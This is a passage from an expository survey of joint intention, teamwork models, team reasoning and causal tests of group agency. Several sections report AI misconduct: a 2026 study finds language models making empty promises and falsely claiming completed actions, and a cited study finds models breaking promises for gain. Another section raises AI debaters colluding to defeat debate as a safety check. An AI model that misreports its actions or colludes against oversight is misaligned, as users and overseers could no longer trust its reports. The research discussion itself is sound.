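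In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, Smith and Cohen restate a later version of the weak goal, which adds a fourth case for an agent that privately learns that the reason for the goal no longer holds. Under the 1990 wording, a robot that heard that the customer had cancelled would have to keep the goal of getting the crate to the top until its partner also knew. With the fourth case, the robot can drop that goal at once but still has to tell its partner about the cancellation.

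A joint intention to do an action a is a joint persistent goal about the action itself:

(JI x y a q) = (JPG x y (DONE x y k?;a) q)

Here k is short for a condition on what the robots believe while they act:

k = (UNTIL (DONE x y a) (MB x y (DOING x y a)))

The question mark and semicolon mean that k holds when the action begins. In words, the two robots are jointly committed to having done a together while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. The need for mutual belief explains why partners say "ready" before they lift and "uh-huh" along the way. A joint intention does not commit either robot to doing its own part regardless of the other. If the rear robot breaks down, the front one may refuse to lift alone, because doing so would be useless or even harmful.

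### The blocked ramp

Halfway up, the front robot's camera shows a steel barrier bolted across the ramp. The rear robot can see only the crate.

The front robot now believes □¬p, so it can no longer have the crate's arrival as a goal, and the joint persistent goal has ended. But the robots do not mutually believe that the task is impossible, because the rear robot does not know about the barrier. The UNTIL clause therefore still applies, and the front robot must still have a weak goal. It cannot satisfy the first case, since it no longer has the goal, or the second, since it does not believe that the crate has arrived. That leaves the third, in which it wants both robots to mutually believe that the crate will never get there. Levesque and colleagues prove that this new goal is persistent, provided that the robot does not change its mind about the barrier, so the robot must still try to inform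 its partner after it has given up on moving the crate.

If the front robot merely stopped, the rear robot would keep pushing a crate that nobody was steering, and the load could slew sideways. If each robot instead quit whenever the other stopped moving, one slipping wheel could end the job. In the theory, a robot that suspects its partner has given up keeps going until the two have settled the status of the goal. This differs from Bratman's account, in which each partner's intention lasts only as long as the other's. Levesque and colleagues argue that such persistence is rational because a robot can count on its partner to tell it when its effort is wasted, and because a team whose members quit at the first doubt would rarely finish anything. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) say that agents accept the overhead of acting jointly in return for sharing the load in a way that survives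 certain failures and misunderstandings.

The word "must" could mislead here, because the UNTIL clause describes what will actually happen, not what the robots ought to do. If the front robot drives off without telling the other, it follows that the two never had a joint persistent goal. The logic can therefore describe teams that keep their commitments and pairs that never had one, but not a team whose member breaks a commitment. Gilbert considers this last case the most important, because the abandoned partner then has standing to complain.

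Under the theory, suspicion can also prevent a joint commitment from forming. If one robot suspects that the other does not share the goal, or even believes that the other suspects it of not sharing the goal, they lack the mutual belief that joint commitment requires. Levesque and colleagues give treaties between wary states as an example and accept that their definitions provide no way to detect deception.

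### Shared plans and group decisions

Two robots could be jointly committed to getting a crate up a ramp and still defeat each other, one steering for the left lane and the other for the right. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans, which they developed during the 1990s from earlier work by Grosz and Candace Sidner, covers the method as well as the goal. As Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, summarise it, a group has a SharedPlan to do something if and only if its members have:

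1. individual intentions that the group do it;
2. mutual belief in a way of doing it, called a recipe, which may be incomplete;
3. individual or group plans for the steps in the recipe;
4. intentions that whoever has taken on a step succeed in it;
5. if the plan is incomplete, a commitment to decide together how to complete it.

The theory distinguishes intending *to* do something oneself from intending *that* something be the case, and it needs no special we-intention. The rear robot intends to push. It also intends that the front robot succeed in steering, which gives it a reason to move a loose cable away from its partner's wheels. The robots can start before they have chosen a lane, as long as they are committed to choosing one together.

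Partners also keep each other informed under the SharedPlans theory, but for a different reason. Tambe compares the two derivations in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*. With a joint intention, an agent reports that a step is finished because it is committed to mutual belief about that step. With a SharedPlan, it reports because it intends that the group do the next step, and it infers that the group cannot do so until everyone knows the last one is finished. The SharedPlan derivation takes more reasoning, but an agent can also use it to work out what else to report. For example, a scout who intends that the others attack from good positions has a reason to give them the enemy's coordinates as well as report that the scouting is finished.

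SharedPlans left open how a group's decisions change its members' intentions. Grosz and Hunsberger add two constraints. The members' intentions about the group's activity must have the same content, and members may change those intentions only in line with a decision of the group. Two friends will not cook together if one intends that they cook dinner today at seven and the other intends that they cook tomorrow at nine. The second constraint keeps their intentions from diverging in this way as their plan develops. It also applies to subgroups, so two robots out of three cannot change lanes by themselves unless the group's rules let a majority decide.

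Grosz and Hunsberger treat a group decision as having a social side, such as a handshake or a count of votes, and a mental side, the intentions that the members then adopt, rather than as an event in a group mind. The social side creates obligations that depend on the kind of decision. When a group picks a recipe, every member must replace the intention "that we do this" with intentions about the recipe's steps. When the group assigns a step to one member, that member must intend to do it, and the others must intend that the member be able to do it. The chosen member then decides for itself how to do the step. Agents typically respond to these obligations by updating their intentions, but they might not. This theory can therefore describe a robot that agreed to take the left lane and then failed to take it, which the logic of joint persistent goals cannot.

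### Power grids and helicopter pilots

Nicholas Jennings applied joint intentions to managing an electricity transport network. In his joint responsibility model, agents commit to both a common goal and a common recipe. Tambe explains that Jennings distinguished the two commitments because dropping them calls for different actions. If the goal is settled, the work is over, but if only the recipe has failed, the agents can look for another. He implemented the model in a system called GRATE*, which appears to have had a team of three agents. One of them, the organiser, notices that a problem needs joint action, assembles a team and makes sure that its members are committed. Tambe thinks GRATE* was probably one of the first systems to apply a general model of teamwork in a complex domain, but notes that its structure has only two levels, one joint goal and one joint plan.

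Tambe needed more levels. His group had been programming simulated helicopter pilots for military training, writing coordination rules for each situation. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, the pilots kept failing in ways the group had not foreseen. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot finished processing its orders first and set off without the rest.

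His replacement, STEAM, consists of 283 general rules about teamwork added to Soar, a software architecture for building agents. To begin a team activity, the leader broadcasts a request and the members confirm it one by one. Smith and Cohen had proved that a request followed by a confirmation creates a joint persistent goal if both agents know that the exchange took place. A pilot can end a team activity only by updating its record of what the team mutually believes, and to do that it has to tell the others. For example, a pilot that spots enemy tanks broadcasts that the current flight plan is over and gives the position of the tanks, and the company evades them together. STEAM takes from SharedPlans the idea of building up a hierarchy of commitments as the plan develops. If nobody has the job of scouting, a capable subteam can volunteer.

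Announcing everything would swamp the radio, so each pilot weighs the cost of a message against the risk of silence. Let B be the value to the team of ending an activity properly, C the cost of a message, τ the probability that the others do not already know, and M the cost of the confusion if they do not. Sending a message is worth B − C, and saying nothing is worth B − τM on average, so a pilot sends a message when

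τM > C

In clear weather, pilots do not announce each waypoint, because the others can see it and little would go wrong if they missed it. They do report tanks, even though the others have probably seen them too, because the consequences would be serious if they had not.

Tambe used STEAM for teams of up to 8 attack helicopters, teams of up to 16 transport helicopters and escorts, and simulated football teams of 11. All 283 of STEAM's rules carried over to the transport missions, with no new coordination rules, while the football players used 110 of them. The helicopter teams took part in about ten military exercises and got favourable reviews from human pilots.

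Tambe also compared this balanced team with a cautious one that always communicated and a reckless one that communicated only when the stakes were high. The cautious team completed its attack missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters the simulation could not run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a transport mission, it performed well with one or two messages, but not when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

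These experiments show that pilots should choose their messages carefully. They provide less evidence about whether joint intentions are the right theory, because all three teams were built on that theory. The evidence for the theory is that STEAM handled all nine of the earlier failures Tambe lists, but he knew about those failures when he designed it. STEAM also avoids the hard part of reaching an agreement, since a subordinate that disagrees with the leader's choice goes along with it.

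### When messages can get lost

Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief eventually. Robots with an unreliable radio cannot count on this, as the "lift at noon" message showed. The classic example of this difficulty is the coordinated-attack problem, in which two allied generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together and lose badly if either attacks alone, but they can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

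Suppose the generals had a procedure that sometimes led both to attack but never let one attack alone. Among the cases in which they attack, consider one in which the fewest messages arrive, and suppose that at least one message does. If the enemy instead captures the last messenger to get through, and any who set out later, the general who sent that messenger notices no difference and still attacks. The other general must then attack too, because the procedure never lets one attack alone. But now they have attacked with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that we started with the fewest. The procedure can therefore work only if the generals would also attack when no message arrives, which means that the messages do not coordinate them.

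Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in general that sending messages cannot create common knowledge if delivery is never certain. If the robot at the barrier knows that its radio can never produce mutual belief, it cannot keep mutual belief as a goal, because agents in this theory cannot have goals they believe to be impossible. Without that goal it has no weak goal, and the two robots are left with the first definition, which fails once either of them learns something alone.

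The theory can avoid this problem because it requires belief, not knowledge. If both robots assume that messages arrive, a single "ramp blocked" message is enough for mutual belief once it is received. Smith and Cohen similarly assume reliable channels and sincere speakers. But if the message is lost, the front robot believes the rear robot has been told, while the rear robot is still pushing.

Engineers can instead settle for making failure unlikely. In STEAM, a leader that hears no answer within a time limit repeats its message. If each transmission has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost, all five copies of a message will be lost once in 100,000 times. Tambe calls establishing mutual belief over uncertain channels a notoriously difficult challenge and leaves the general problem for later work.

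Levesque and colleagues point out that the reason q can include a deadline. If both robots were built with the same deadline of half past twelve and have accurate clocks, their commitment ends for both at that moment, whether or not the radio works.

It also helps to design the task so that a short period of disagreement does little harm. The generals' problem is hard because attacking alone is a disaster. If the crate has a brake, a rear robot that keeps pushing for another ten seconds only wastes some battery power. STEAM's inequality allows for this kind of disagreement. τ may never reach zero, but a pilot can stop sending messages once τM is smaller than C. Lifting the crate at the same moment, however, is like the generals' attack, so the robots need a shared clock or a way to feel through the load that the partner has begun to lift.

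### Do language-model agents keep their word?

A rule made STEAM's pilots tell their partners when an activity was over. Language-model agents usually have no such rule. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) notes that formal models of teamwork were often developed for known teams whose members work at the same time, whereas people and AI agents increasingly work on long projects at different times. The logical theory predicts that partners will use signals such as checking and acknowledging to establish understanding, but the paper also cites a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models produce fewer of these signals than people do.

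An agent can keep a promise to report something later only if it will be running later. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes, for example, cannot keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow". In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take this into account. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or set-up can carry it out. They also counted two other failures: saying that something has been done when it has not, and promising something possible without making the tool call needed to do it.

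They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, for example to remember an allergy or to tell the user when a software test finishes. They gave these to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters in five set-ups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock, and basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. Half of the runs included a plain statement of what the agent could do after its reply. Using two personas, a general assistant and a customer-service agent, they collected 23,440 responses, which another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, helped label.

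With no tools and no statement, the general assistant failed in 45.9 percent of responses. It made an empty promise in 37.2 percent and claimed to have done something it had not in 8.7 percent. Failure rates ranged from 35.5 percent for the best model to 59.7 percent for the worst. A scheduler reduced the overall rate to 14.8 percent, but the models still failed to make the tool call for 7.6 percent of the promises that needed one. That last figure excludes replies that mainly asked the user for details.

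Tang and colleagues compared three remedies: the plain statement of facts, instructions to call the right tool or say no, and an automatic checker that had the model rewrite any reply that failed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Wrongly refused requests, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
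| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting works best, but it only makes the reply honest. The user learns there will be no reminder, even though the agent could have set one.

The headline rate probably overstates how often this happens in practice. The checker tends to mark as failures responses that human readers consider honest refusals or questions. Counting every such disagreement in the models' favour lowers the rate to 31.5 percent. More than half of the requests were written from templates, because real chat logs contained almost no requests for a chatbot to do something later. The models failed on 26.2 percent of requests taken from voice-assistant commands, and on 18.8 percent of requests to watch for an event and report it, which come closest to the duty in a joint intention.

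The problem is also much smaller in a stronger model. With no tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent of responses, and in 5,860 responses it never claimed to have done something it had not. With a scheduler, it failed to make the necessary call for 1.2 percent of its promises. It graded its own replies, but the gap is probably too large to be explained by that.

*Empty Commitments* studies one assistant's promises to a user, so it tests only a precondition for joint commitment. An agent that knows what it can do later may still choose not to do it. Tang and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues in which models in strategic settings broke public promises when they gained by it. Better knowledge of their own tools would not have stopped them. STEAM's pilots did not have this choice, because their software prevented them from leaving a team activity before updating the team's record.

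## Testing whether a group behaves like one rational agent

Tambe could make sure his pilots kept their commitments because he wrote their software. An outsider often cannot inspect what the members of a group believe or have promised, but may be able to change their circumstances and watch how they react. Jørgensen and colleagues use such changes to define a group agent, which they call a collective agent. They write one causal model of the individual members and a simpler one in which a single rational agent replaces them. The group is an agent if the simpler model correctly predicts what the group does, including when someone intervenes.

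### Causal games

A causal game is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some of its variables are decisions, and each decision-maker has a utility, a number measuring how good an outcome is for it. Suppose two robots have to take a crate up a two-lane ramp. Arrows run from robot 1's choice of lane, D₁, and robot 2's choice, D₂, to U, which measures how well the trip goes.

This diagram shows what the robots do but not why. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, for every variable in the diagram. Ũ is the rule that turns lanes into payoffs, and D̃₁ is robot 1's policy, the rule it uses to pick a lane based on what it observes. A robot whose policy is "take whichever lane is dry" may switch lanes after rain without changing its policy. If the customer starts paying for speed and the robot therefore adopts "take the shorter lane",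 the change in Ũ has changed its policy.

Policies can depend on each other, since robot 1's best lane depends on robot 2's policy and vice versa. A solution of the model assigns every mechanism variable a value consistent with the rest. If each robot picks its best policy given the other's, the solutions are the game's Nash equilibria, in which neither robot could do better by changing only its own policy.

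The theory does not impose one standard of rational choice. Instead, a rationality relation lists the policies that an agent with utility U might rationally adopt in each context c̃, where the context consists of every mechanism except the agent's own. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response, which puts a policy s̃ on the list if

E(U; s̃, c̃) ≥ E(U; s̃′, c̃) for every available policy s̃′

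A policy is optimal in a context if no other policy gives more utility on average in that context. A mechanism is an agent with utility U if it adopts an optimal policy in every context. A robot that takes the best lane today by luck, but would take a worse one in other traffic, is not an agent in this sense.

A crane bolted to face left does qualify, if its utility is highest when it faces left. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two contexts, c̃ and c̃′, after observing the same things:

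P(S | Pa_S; c̃) ≠ P(S | Pa_S; c̃′)

Here S is the agent's decision and Pa_S stands for what it observes when it decides.

### Replacing several agents with one

To compare the two models, the modeller needs a dictionary between them. It matches each variable in the simple model with one or more in the detailed model, for example the pair's single decision D* with D₁ and D₂. A function τ translates values, so that "robot 1 goes left" and "robot 2 goes left" become "the pair goes left-left". Another function, ω, translates interventions on mechanisms, so that a new payoff rule for the robots becomes a new payoff rule for the pair. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention ỹ that ω can translate,

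P(τ(V); ỹ) = P(V*; ω(ỹ))

V stands for the ordinary variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. On the left, someone intervenes on the members' situation, lets the members settle into an equilibrium and then summarises the result. On the right, they summarise the intervention first and then let the single agent settle. Both sides must give the same probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the two models must allow the same set of outcomes. This must also hold when nobody intervenes.

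In a strong abstraction, every setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the members, so a tester can in principle check all of the simple model's predictions.

### The actor and the critic

Many programs that learn from rewards have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are, and the actor's utility is the critic's prediction. Together they seem to pursue the reward, although neither part has the reward as its utility.

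Suppose that such a program steers a robot up the ramp. The crate reaches the top, which earns a reward of 1, with probability 0.9 if the wheels grip and 0.1 if they slip. The wheels grip with probability 0.2 in the left lane and 0.8 in the right. The critic's best predictions are

left: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

right: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The critic's loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the reward. Its average loss is the same for an accurate prediction of 0.26 as for an accurate 0.74, so it has no preference for success. The actor picks the right lane because the prediction is higher there. If oil on the right lane reversed the two lanes' grip while the critic's predictions were stuck at their old values, the actor would keep going right. With a working critic, the predictions would swap and the actor would go left.

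The pair therefore picks the lane with the better chance of reward, whatever the probabilities are. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one agent that maximises reward directly is a strong abstraction of the pair. In the proof, the critic's best prediction for each lane equals the expected reward, so the actor and the single agent compare the same two numbers.

According to a standard test on the diagram, neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state in between (here, whether the wheels grip), but the system as a whole clearly does. In earlier work, Kenton and colleagues responded to this puzzle by suggesting that the system be drawn as a single agent, but they didn't explain what justified this. The abstraction provides that justification.

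The single-agent model can replace the model of the pair only under certain interventions. It has no counterpart to the critic, so ω cannot translate an intervention that tampers with the critic's predictions, and the single-agent model would get the resulting behaviour wrong. The proof also assumes that the critic already predicts perfectly, which is not true early in training.

### Members that never adapt

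Jørgensen and colleagues also show that a group's decision in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. Each member must have an independent mechanism, meaning that it keeps the same policy in every context. The simple model must be a strong abstraction, and τ must preserve every difference in what the members observe.

To see why, take any two contexts for the group. Because the abstraction is strong, each results from some intervention on the detailed model. The members' policies are the same after both interventions, so they act the same way given the same observations. Since τ loses no information about those observations, the group also acts the same way given what it observes. By the abstraction condition, the agent in the simple model must then behave identically in both contexts. This makes it trivial, because a non-trivial agent would behave differently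 in at least two contexts.

The requirement about observations is needed because merging different observations can make a rigid group look adaptable. For example, two robots might always stop at a red light and go at a green one, while a simple model records only that the light is on. If someone makes green more common, the group will go more often "when the light is on", although neither robot has changed its policy.

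If the proposition's conditions hold, the crate-pushing swarm, like the bolted crane, is not a non-trivial agent after all. Ascribing a goal to the swarm predicts its movements, but its robots follow a fixed rule and would keep pushing even if delivering the crate had become harmful.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this one to check debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate can fail if the debaters collude, effectively forming one agent with a different aim. For language models, however, the result depends on how the modeller classifies the prompt. A deployed model usually has fixed weights, so the rule that maps its input text to output text does not change. If a prompt describing new payoffs counts as an observation, every such model has an independent mechanism, and the proposition rules out non-trivial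 group agency almost automatically. If the prompt counts as a change of context, the models do adapt and the proposition does not apply. The first reading offers little reassurance, because it also covers the worrying case in which debaters read about a new payoff and start to collude.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two agents can fail the test even if they have the same utility. Suppose the two robots each get 2 if they both take the right lane, 1 if they both take the left, and 0 if they take different lanes.

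Each robot's best response is to take the lane its partner takes. This gives two equilibria, both right and both left, and in the second neither robot can improve the result by switching lanes alone. A single agent that controlled both robots would always choose right-right. The abstraction condition fails because the detailed model allows two outcomes and the simple one allows only one. If the robots can randomise, there is a third equilibrium, which *Team Reasoning* describes for a game with the same payoffs. Each robot picks the better lane with probability 1/3, and their average payoff is only 2/3.

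Giving the single agent a different utility would not help, because the simple model has exactly one solution for each payoff rule. As long as τ distinguishes the two lanes, no single agent of this kind can represent a pair that might settle on either.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair does form one agent under a different standard, which they call first-mover rationality. Each robot chooses as if its partner would see the choice and respond to it. Each then expects 2 from going right and 1 from going left, so both go right, as the single agent would. Each wrongly assumes that it moves first, but this does no harm because they want the same thing.

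Choosing as if you were the first mover can do harm when the players' goals differ. In a standard game called the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one gets a payoff of 2 at the opera and 1 at the football, and the other gets the reverse. If both choose as first movers, each picks their favorite, so they go to different places and get nothing.

### Team reasoning

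Game theorists call the two-lane game Hi-Lo. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports that the overwhelming majority of people in experiments choose the better option, but standard game theory cannot explain why. Even if it is common knowledge that both players are rational, it follows only that each should go right if they expect the other to go right, and left if they expect the other to go left.

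Team reasoning, in which each player asks what "we" should do, can explain it. Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and others developed the theory, and Gold and Sugden write the reasoning as an argument with four premises:

1. I am a member of group S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that each member identifies with S, which means thinking of S as a single unit of agency.
3. It is common knowledge in S that each member wants to maximise U.
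4. It is common knowledge in S that the combination of actions A is the only one that maximises U.

Each robot concludes that it should do its part in A, so both go right. If they reason this way under every payoff rule that has a single best combination, they always do what the single agent would do, so they pass the abstraction test for those rules.

The argument doesn't determine which lane to choose if both are equally good, because premise 4 is then false. First-mover rationality has the same weakness, since it permits either lane and the robots may choose differently. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) defines a team reasoning equilibrium as any combination that maximises the team's utility. This definition allows ties but includes no rule for breaking them.

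Gold and Sugden argue that changing what agents want cannot do the work of team reasoning. They take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the partner gets 0. A selfish player defects, because this pays more whatever the other does. Now let each player care about the average of the two payoffs instead:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
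|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 8 | 5 |
| I defect | 5 | 6 |

Neither player now gains by exploiting the other, but this is a variant of Hi-Lo, and both defecting is still an equilibrium. Engineers create games of this kind when they train several programs on one team score. The programs then share a goal, but they may still get stuck on a worse outcome that no program can escape alone.

What makes someone reason as a team member is a separate question. Bacharach thought it depended on framing, so that the thought of "us" comes to some players and not to others. Suppose it comes to each player independently with probability p, and that a player to whom it does not come defects. If the players who think as a team cooperate, the average payoff is

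8p² + 10p(1 − p) + 6(1 − p)² = 6 − 2p + 4p²

If the players who reason as a team defect, the team's expected payoff is 6. Cooperating gives the team more than that only if p, the probability that a player reasons this way, is above one half. Bacharach used this approach to explain why typically 40 to 50 percent of people cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. A designer can set p to 1 among robots from the same workshop, but not for a partner that another company built.

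### Countries as agents

Real groups rarely match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version of their test on simulated voters. Five countries with 1,000 citizens between them each vote on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

U_ci = a_ci q_c − b_ci q_c² − d_ci Q²

where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The term with a is the benefit of polluting, the term with b makes further pollution less attractive, and the term with d is the harm from everyone's pollution. The simulated interventions reduce a by various amounts for different citizens, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might.

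In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form and coefficients A_c, B_c and D_c. Setting the derivative with respect to q_c to zero gives its best response:

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q, where α_c = A_c/B_c and δ_c = D_c/B_c

The researchers estimated δ_c from how a country reacted when only foreign citizens' preferences changed. They then used a neural network as ω, which maps the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences to a value of α_c for each country. They trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others.

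They compared three voting systems. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total utility for its citizens. In median voting, the country adopts the median citizen's choice. Under a random dictator, one citizen chosen at random decides. The errors in the table are averaged over the tests and summed across the five countries. For the first two systems, the baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention. For the random dictator, it predicts the average of those levels over many draws.

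| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error of the simple model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

The VCG result is a check on the method. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility, so mathematically each country is exactly one agent. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from imperfect training. The median-voting result is more informative, because nobody had proved that a country of median voters would fit the simple model. In the largest country, with 412 citizens, the error in predicting pollution was 0.035, against a baseline of 0.479. Each country votes on a single number, so the discursive dilemma does not arise.

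The result for random dictators is harder to interpret. Once the lots are drawn, each country acts exactly like a single agent with its dictator's preferences. The simple model fails because it predicts one level of pollution, when the actual level depends on who was drawn. Much of the error therefore reflects unpredictability rather than a lack of agency. A country with a new ruler every day might be perfectly rational each day and still have no stable goals that an outsider could learn.

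The low errors also provide less evidence of agency than they seem to. For any five pollution levels at all, setting

α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q)

for each country makes those levels the exact equilibrium of the simple model. The network can choose a new α_c for every intervention, so the assumption that countries are rational agents hardly restricts what it can fit. The success with median voting mainly shows that pollution depends on citizens' preferences in a regular way that a network can learn. A comparison with a network that predicted pollution directly, with no agents in it, would show whether the agents helped.

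A stricter test would require a country's α to depend only on its own citizens. If only foreigners change their preferences, α must then stay the same, and the country's pollution must change linearly with the world total. The estimates of δ_c already rely on this prediction, but the published results do not show how well it holds for median voting. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

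### How much the modeller decides

Under a definition based on prediction, anything counts as an agent if its utility is constant, because every policy is a best response when all outcomes are equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that such a description predicts nothing. Requiring non-triviality solves only part of the problem. It excludes mechanisms that never change, but not a robot that switches policies for no reason whenever the payoff rule changes, which would also maximise a constant utility. A useful test needs a utility that rules out some behaviour, as the reward does in the actor-critic example.

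*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) objects more generally that every system with inputs and outputs can be explained well in terms of some goal. It argues that deciding whether a system has a goal in any meaningful sense therefore requires a reference point, and that the choice of that point is nearly always arbitrary. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from either behaviour or a model's internals. It proposes instead studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

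The choice of dictionary between the models leaves as much freedom as the choice of utility. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies causal abstraction as a way to find which algorithm a neural network implements. It proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be perfectly aligned with any network if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, even networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, could be aligned almost perfectly. The voting simulation has a milder form of this problem. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately put few restrictions on ω in the definition, on the grounds that suitable restrictions depend on the application.

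The test is still useful despite these objections. If an investigator fixes the utility and the dictionary before intervening, the intervention can show that their claim is false. For example, someone who claims that the moderation programs on a social network jointly aim to shift users' politics could specify the direction, predict what the programs would do if one way of shifting users were blocked, and then block it. The claim would still be relative to a chosen description, as most useful claims about firms and governments are.

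Equilibrium models also leave out learning. Suppose the two robots start in different lanes, and both keep switching at the same moment to the lane the other just used. They never match, so they never earn anything. The causal game lists only the outcomes in which they match. Jørgensen and colleagues note that learning programs can produce such cycles and that the paper's models do not naturally describe them. Leaving out learning also matters when there are several equilibria, because the history of learning can determine which one the group reaches.

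### From agency to intention

Knowing what an agent maximises is not enough to determine what it intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which was inside. Bob foresaw both results but intended only to get the money. Under the paper's definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

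Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative. The main condition for intending an outcome O is

E(U; π) ≤ E(U; π′, with O fixed as it would be under π)

An agent may act for several reasons at once, so O can also belong to a set of outcomes that together satisfy the condition. The set must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.

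Ward and colleagues add a version that an observer can apply without knowing the agent's utility. The observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent behaves optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Told to make a user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. In another conversation, it translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The refusal therefore doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4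 had intended to teach the user, as a naive reading of the test would imply. A verbal intervention can easily change more than the outcome it was meant to fix. These were also single demonstrations, not a systematic experiment.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention covers only models with one decision, but abstraction can reduce a model of a group to one of these. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. In the detailed model of the actor and the critic, the actor's path runs from the choice of lane to the critic's prediction without passing through the wheels, and the critic's path runs from its prediction to its accuracy. In the simple model, the pair's path runs from the choice of lane through the wheels to the reward. The pair can therefore intend that the wheels grip, although neither part can. Under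 the definition's main condition, the pair does intend this, because the left lane would be just as good if it gave as much grip as the right.

Whether the members of a group share an intention may depend on facts that their behaviour does not reveal. Gold and Sugden (2007) argue in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* that a collective intention is one that results from team reasoning. Suppose two robots are playing Hi-Lo, where each scores 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left and 0 if they choose different lanes. Each might go right because it thinks its partner is equally likely to take either lane, so going right scores 1 on average and going left scores 0.5. Or each might go right because that is its part in the best plan for the pair. The robots behave the same way in both cases, but only in the second do they have a collective intention, which belongs to the pair as a whole.

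An experimenter could try to distinguish the two cases by convincing one robot that its partner usually goes left. A robot that reasoned individually would go left too, while one that still trusted its partner to reason as a team member would not. The abstraction test does not include this intervention, because ω translates only changes to the pair's policy as a whole and to the payoffs.

Gold and Sugden look to reasoning because they think accounts based on the content of intentions count too many cases as joint action. Suppose that whenever two people meet over some resource, one always takes all of it and the other always backs down, since each expects this of the other. Their intentions fit together, and both know it. Gold and Sugden argue that this seems to satisfy the core conditions of Searle's and Bratman's accounts, although nobody would call it acting together. Bratman can exclude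 the case by requiring that partners be ready to help each other, but Gold and Sugden think that requirement relies on the idea of cooperation that the account should explain.

### When a group and its members shape each other

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made of agents, and compares this to the study of conflict before game theory. Like Jørgensen and colleagues, Kulveit treats a group as an agent when doing so helps to predict its behavior. The theory he wants must also describe groups that gain agency at their members' expense, and beliefs and goals at one level that concern another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal or employees want the company to change course. He hopes it could eventually express what it means for a group to be kind to its members.

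Kulveit also requires a group and its members to be the same type of mathematical object, so that groups can be members of larger groups. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. Causal abstraction meets it, since the pair is an agent in the same sense as each robot. But causal abstraction is less suited to describing influence between levels. The detailed and simple models are two descriptions of one system, so the company in the simple model cannot act on the employees in the detailed one. Representing a company that makes its staff more loyal would require a single model containing both the company and its staff.

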